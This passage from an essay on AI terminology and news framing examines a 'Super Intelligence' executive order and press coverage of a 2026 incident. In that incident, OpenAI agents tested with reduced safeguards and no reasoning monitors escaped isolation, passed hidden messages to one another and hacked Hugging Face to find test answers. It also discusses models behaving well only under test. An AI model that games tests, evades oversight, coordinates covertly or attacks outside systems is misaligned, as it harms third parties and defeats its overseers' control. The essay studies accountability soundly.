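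Kyle warned in both his statement and his letter that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, a warning that fits the institute's new name badly. He cited the International AI Safety Report, whose chair, Yoshua Bengio, is also one of Williams-King's co-authors.

Suppose an AI agent has to write software that passes a set of tests, and it disables the tests because that is the quickest way to finish. No outsider has attacked anything. An engineer could call this a design fault, since the training rewarded finishing the job, and change the rewards. But if the agent could also recognise when it was being tested and behave well only then, the usual safety checks would be unreliable, because they depend on faults still being present during an inspection.

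Security specialists already face this problem when they run suspicious programs inside a simulated computer, because some malicious programs look for signs of the simulation and stay harmless until they reach a real machine. Williams-King and colleagues expect that a sufficiently devious model could do the same. Some AI researchers therefore design safeguards as if the model were trying to get around them, whether or not it is, an approach they call AI control.

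Treating a model as an adversary is useful for testing it but is a bad way to assign blame. A burglar deserves most of the blame for a break-in, but when an AI agent misbehaves, a company has trained it, chosen its rewards and given it access to other systems. Treating the agent as the enemy could make the company look like a victim of its own product. When harm originates in a model, testers should therefore use security methods, but the maker should be held responsible for the design, as safety engineers assume.

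Lutnick's task list leaves less room for this kind of harm than Kyle's statement does. It mentions "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' AI systems. Evaluators who found such behaviour in an American model would have to treat it as a "demonstrable" risk. That standard is awkward for behaviour that may not appear when evaluators try to demonstrate it.

### "Super Intelligence"

In September 2026 President Trump went further and renamed the whole technology. His Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". His stated reason was that today's systems far exceed what people envisioned when the older term came into use. "It's not artificial, it's super," he said in December, as quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes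 confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

The legal meaning stayed the same. The order defines Super Intelligence using the existing statutory definition of AI, a machine-based system that pursues goals set by people and can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". That definition covers spam filters, whereas researchers normally use "superintelligence" for an AI that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* explains that existing statutes, regulations and contracts stand, and that the scope of federal law will change only if Congress amends it. Trump's science adviser had until 28 November to propose a definition for Congress to consider, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026).

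Agencies changed their wording unevenly. Inside the Suits counted 45 uses of "AI" on the government's AI.gov site on 2 October and none on 29 October, when the site was SI.gov. A NIST page from 2017 is now titled *Super intelligence*. According to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026), the department extended the term to emails, speeches and job titles but left legal language and historical records unchanged. Giella found that half of the 12 projects listed in an Energy Department announcement about Super Intelligence still used "AI". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old term.

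The order comes closer than either renaming to testing the effect of an official word. Lutnick changed an institute's name and duties together, so nobody can separate their effects. Trump left the legal definition unchanged, but he also signed an accord with AI companies the same day and set up a task force soon afterwards, either of which could have caused any later change in policy.

The most likely harm is confusion. In early December Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. The term usually means an AI far beyond human ability, but in the government's new usage his ban would cover spam filters. Representative Ted Lieu said Congress would reserve "SI" for models at or near superintelligence. Wiley also expects problems if federal terms differ from those in state laws, industry standards and companies' compliance programmes.

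The day before Trump signed the order, Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, criticised both "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence", the new term Trump had promoted at the United Nations the previous week. Sinha argues that such words "actively distort our cognitive understanding" and derail law and policy. "Artificial intelligence" was partly a brand. The computer scientist John McCarthy chose it in 1955 largely to distinguish a workshop he wanted funded from the rival field of cybernetics. Sinha also objects to "hallucination" for a model's false statements, because it implies a mind that normally perceives the truth, and to "rogue agency" for software that exceeds its limits.

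The history shows that Trump replaced one promotional term with another. Sinha's claims about the effects are less well supported, since the essay has no measurements and experiments have found that changing single words usually has little effect. The statute is also a counterexample, because it defines AI without mentioning minds or human abilities, and the order did not change that definition.

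## How journalists described the 2026 Hugging Face security incident

Two months before Sinha objected to the phrase "rogue agency", news reports in several countries said that OpenAI's models "went rogue". In July 2026, during a test, AI agents running on those models escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had lowered the safeguards itself, and no outsider had jailbroken the models. A journalist could therefore truthfully describe what the software did or what the company did, and that choice might change whom readers blamed.

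### What OpenAI and Hugging Face reported

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had been measuring how well its models could hack. It was running ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents weren't supposed to have open internet access. To see the most they could do, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests and had left off the classifiers that normally block dangerous ones.

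On 26 August, OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which mentions another missing safeguard. The company has monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

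The agents were working on separate exercises and had no permission to communicate, but they found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet. Some went looking for the answers at Hugging Face, where they ran commands on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. The break-in did not improve their scores. Most already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed the grading software would also check how they had found it.

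Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) raised two possibilities, "a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one". Both assume an outsider who gets around a developer's safeguards or picks a model without any, and neither was right. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack, commercial models refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

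### Six reports compared

Reuters' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (Satter, 2026) reported that an agent "managed to escape containment". The German broadcaster DW also used "went rogue" in its headline, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) said the models had hacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test. Axios used a drier headline, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* and Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* both quote experts who dispute the word "rogue".

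These six reports came from web searches for the incident and were chosen because their full text was available. Some of the searches included "rogue", "escaped" or "accidentally", which favours reports that use those words. The sample shows a range of wording but is too small to show how common each kind was. The table's last column lists anyone the journalist or a quoted expert presents as able to prevent a repeat.

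| Report | Headline verb | Subject of the verb | Mentions lowered safeguards? | Who could prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satter | Went rogue | AI models | No | AI labs and government evaluators |
| Fatimah | Went rogue, hacked | AI model | No | Nobody named |
| Kahn and Forlini | Broke out, hacked | AI models | Yes | OpenAI |
| Axios | Caused (a breach) | One of OpenAI's models | Yes | Nobody named |
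| NPR | Blamed | OpenAI | Yes | OpenAI |
| Scientific American | None | None, but the hack is "OpenAI's" | Yes | OpenAI |

NPR's headline is the only one with OpenAI, which ran the test, as its subject, and it describes the company blaming its models. But a headline is a poor guide to its article. Satter's headline uses the word "rogue", yet he quotes Katie Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5, saying that labs and government evaluators need to get better at containing and monitoring AI. Axios chose its words more carefully but named nobody who could prevent another incident.

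More seriously, two of the reports don't mention that the safeguards had been lowered. Someone who read only those could reasonably conclude that the models had overcome OpenAI's full protections. A journalist can use the word "rogue" and still include this detail, as NPR did when it reported that the agents had been working with "reduced guardrails".

Editors also put different headlines on almost the same text. Pakistan's Express Tribune ran Reuters' *OpenAI models 'go rogue'* (2026), while Fiji's FBC News ran nearly the same story as *OpenAI AI agent escapes test, hacks Hugging Face platform* (2026). Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) makes the hack sound accidental, whereas in Fortune's headline the models hacked "in order to cheat". "By mistake" describes OpenAI, which didn't mean to hack anyone, much better than it describes the agents,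 which were looking for a way in.

Satter and Fatimah attributed the word "rogue" to OpenAI, as did Conger in the New York Times story *How AI model went rogue and attacked a digital library*. OpenAI's statement of 21 July doesn't contain the word. The company wrote that the models were "hyperfocused" and went to "extreme lengths", which also describes them as if they had human motives. "Went rogue" may be a fair summary of what OpenAI described, but a reader could easily think the company had chosen the phrase.

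### The advice against "go rogue"

In October, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* advised reporters to avoid the phrase. The columnist Anika Collier Navaroli compares the agents to a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi by working out that the password was a surname and room number, which nobody would describe as escaping containment. Navaroli argues that when journalists borrow companies' human-sounding language, they make it harder to hold those companies accountable for design flaws. She recommends asking experts, and quotes a September warning from the Associated Press that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". The agency wants reporters to explain what a system does and who built it. In July, AP's own *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Models Broke Free From Human Control* (2026) had said that OpenAI "blamed rogue AI models".

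Her comparison is a little awkward, because she attributes the child's success partly to "a ton of motivation", which the Associated Press says AI lacks, and the child also had a room at the hotel. But her point about accountability is good, and others made it too. The social scientist Hannes Cools told NPR that switching off safeguards "is a human decision". *When You Talk to Your Pet Brick, Does It Talk Back?*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, calls the matter an engineering problem. Davis's *AI needs a new vocabulary*, an opinion piece in a trade magazine, adds that describing AI in human terms can exaggerate the threat.

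The computer scientist Cal Newport blames the test in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*. He argues that software built for hacking exercises had done some hacking, and that the real problem was OpenAI's "sloppiness". He cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received warnings about a possible "breakaway hacking incident" and that its staff were unsurprised when one happened.

OpenAI reported in August that 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any of its models before the incident, and that some may have had no known solution. Those 198 made up 22% of the exercises but 93% of those the agents discussed in messages to one another during the incident. The agents evidently went off task mostly when they were stuck. OpenAI now rewards models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping. It also found that the same kind of agent was over 100 times less likely to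 attack its surroundings when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get.

Lowering the safeguards was probably not the main error. With refusals switched on, a test of hacking ability would mostly measure how often a model refuses. Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of the security company Abundant Security, told Scientific American that tests with lowered safeguards had been normal for years. He thought OpenAI should have cut the test environment off from the outside world. Stephen Casper of Harvard said the environment appeared to be neither well isolated nor well monitored.

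"Rogue" also misleadingly suggests that the events were sudden. A story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) begins with OpenAI's staff instead of its models, and reports that the staff "didn't notice for weeks" that agents were sharing notes. According to OpenAI's later account, in late May one team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant these observations were. They had the affected system rebuilt, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. The agents were back online within days. OpenAI has less excuse for missing these warnings than it would have if its models had changed without notice.

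Banking also uses the word "rogue". After a "rogue trader" lost the Swiss bank UBS about $2.3 billion in 2011, the British regulator fined the bank £29.7 million for weak controls. Calling the trader a rogue didn't protect UBS, and calling an AI system rogue needn't protect the company behind it, as long as someone asks about the company's controls.

### What wording about tests can hide

In Scientific American, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defended the word "rogue". He thinks the word fits if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended and doesn't imply that the model had developed malicious goals. In the same article, the security professor Alan Woodward said the agent had not gone rogue, because it "was asked to do something, and it did it". Hobbhahn replied, in effect, that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do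 it. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University told NPR that he had never seen a language model act with so much autonomy in a hacking operation.

Hobbhahn has the stronger argument. An employer who tells a salesman to meet a target hasn't told him to rob a customer. OpenAI also published written reasoning in which one agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" before continuing. A second agent paused over the same problem, then resumed when another agent left a message telling it to go ahead. Some agents refused to take part, including one that wrote, "Clearly unethical. We won't."

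Written reasoning isn't a reliable record of why a model acts, and the agents may have differed partly by chance. Even so, a reader who learns only that a test was faulty won't learn any of this. In a July post, Newport described a piece of software carrying out one odd plan and concluded that nothing "fundamentally surprising" had happened. By August it was clear that agents with separate tasks had divided up work and passed on instructions, which is much stranger than a badly isolated test.

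The difference matters for the remedy. OpenAI found that cheating had become more common during an earlier training run and that training had reinforced it, so a better test environment would not be enough, and the company is also changing how it trains its models. OpenAI is responsible for that training too, so describing the agents' behaviour in detail doesn't excuse the company, although the critics of "rogue" sometimes write as if it would.

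Neutral wording can protect a company too. OpenAI headed its first statement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The heading doesn't mention a rogue or a hacker, and it presents the company whose test caused the break-in only as a partner in dealing with it. It would be plainer to say that OpenAI tested its agents' hacking skills without its usual safeguards, and they broke into another company to look for the test answers. That wording describes both the company's decision and the agents' behaviour without taking a position on whether software can want anything.

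### Headlines about the Fable 5 withdrawal

A month earlier, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, some headlines had people and institutions as their subjects. Axios described how "Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable", and Fortune traced the shutdown to "a warning from Amazon". The headlines differed partly because the June shutdown came about mainly through phone calls and a government order, whereas in July nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. But people had also decided how to run OpenAI's test, and the headlines on most of the six reports left that out.

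Descriptions of the danger varied more than the subjects did. "Jailbreak" suggests that someone had broken Fable's protections and could now get at whatever was behind them. Moussouris described an ordinary request to fix code, which suggests a programmer at work. Both referred to the same finding by Amazon's researchers, but a reader who saw only the first description would have had a very different idea of whether the government had overreacted than a reader who saw only the second. Fatimah's report for DW used neither description, and said in one sentence that Anthropic "was forced to pull" its models over concerns that they could give hackers dangerous abilities. Readers of that sentence would think the models themselves were the problem, and wouldn't learn that the dispute was about a safeguard or that the US government had forced the withdrawal.

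### Effects on readers and lawmakers

Myra Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of language on a larger scale in *AnthroScore*. They had a language model estimate how easily "he" or "she", as opposed to "it", could replace the name of a technology in a sentence, and applied this measure to 15 years of research papers and to news articles that cited them. Human-like wording became more common in the papers over time and was most common in those about language models. News headlines had more of it than the papers the articles cited. This fits Navaroli's complaint about journalists, but the trend in the papers suggests that researchers were increasingly writing this way too.

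Human-like wording may not affect readers, so experiments that test its effects are more useful here. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Nanna Inie and colleagues showed 954 people descriptions of invented AI products, in either human-like or plainer language. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in human terms. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Ziv Epstein and colleagues found that describing an image-making program as an agent rather than a tool changed how people divided credit and responsibility among those involved.

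The second result is closer to the dispute over "rogue", because critics of the word worry more about blame than trust. It also fits the research on metaphor, in which wording affected beliefs more than attitudes. But a painting is very different from a break-in, and neither experiment used news reports. The two Reuters headlines from Pakistan and Fiji would suit an experiment that did, since the text below them is nearly the same.

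On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on a government order. They named the Hugging Face incident as an example, but the headlines probably didn't prompt the bill. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the draft was dated 13 July, three days before anyone outside the companies had heard of the break-in. The bill would also require developers to report certain dangerous events, but only those that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a structured test, so the company apparently wouldn't have had to report the break-in.
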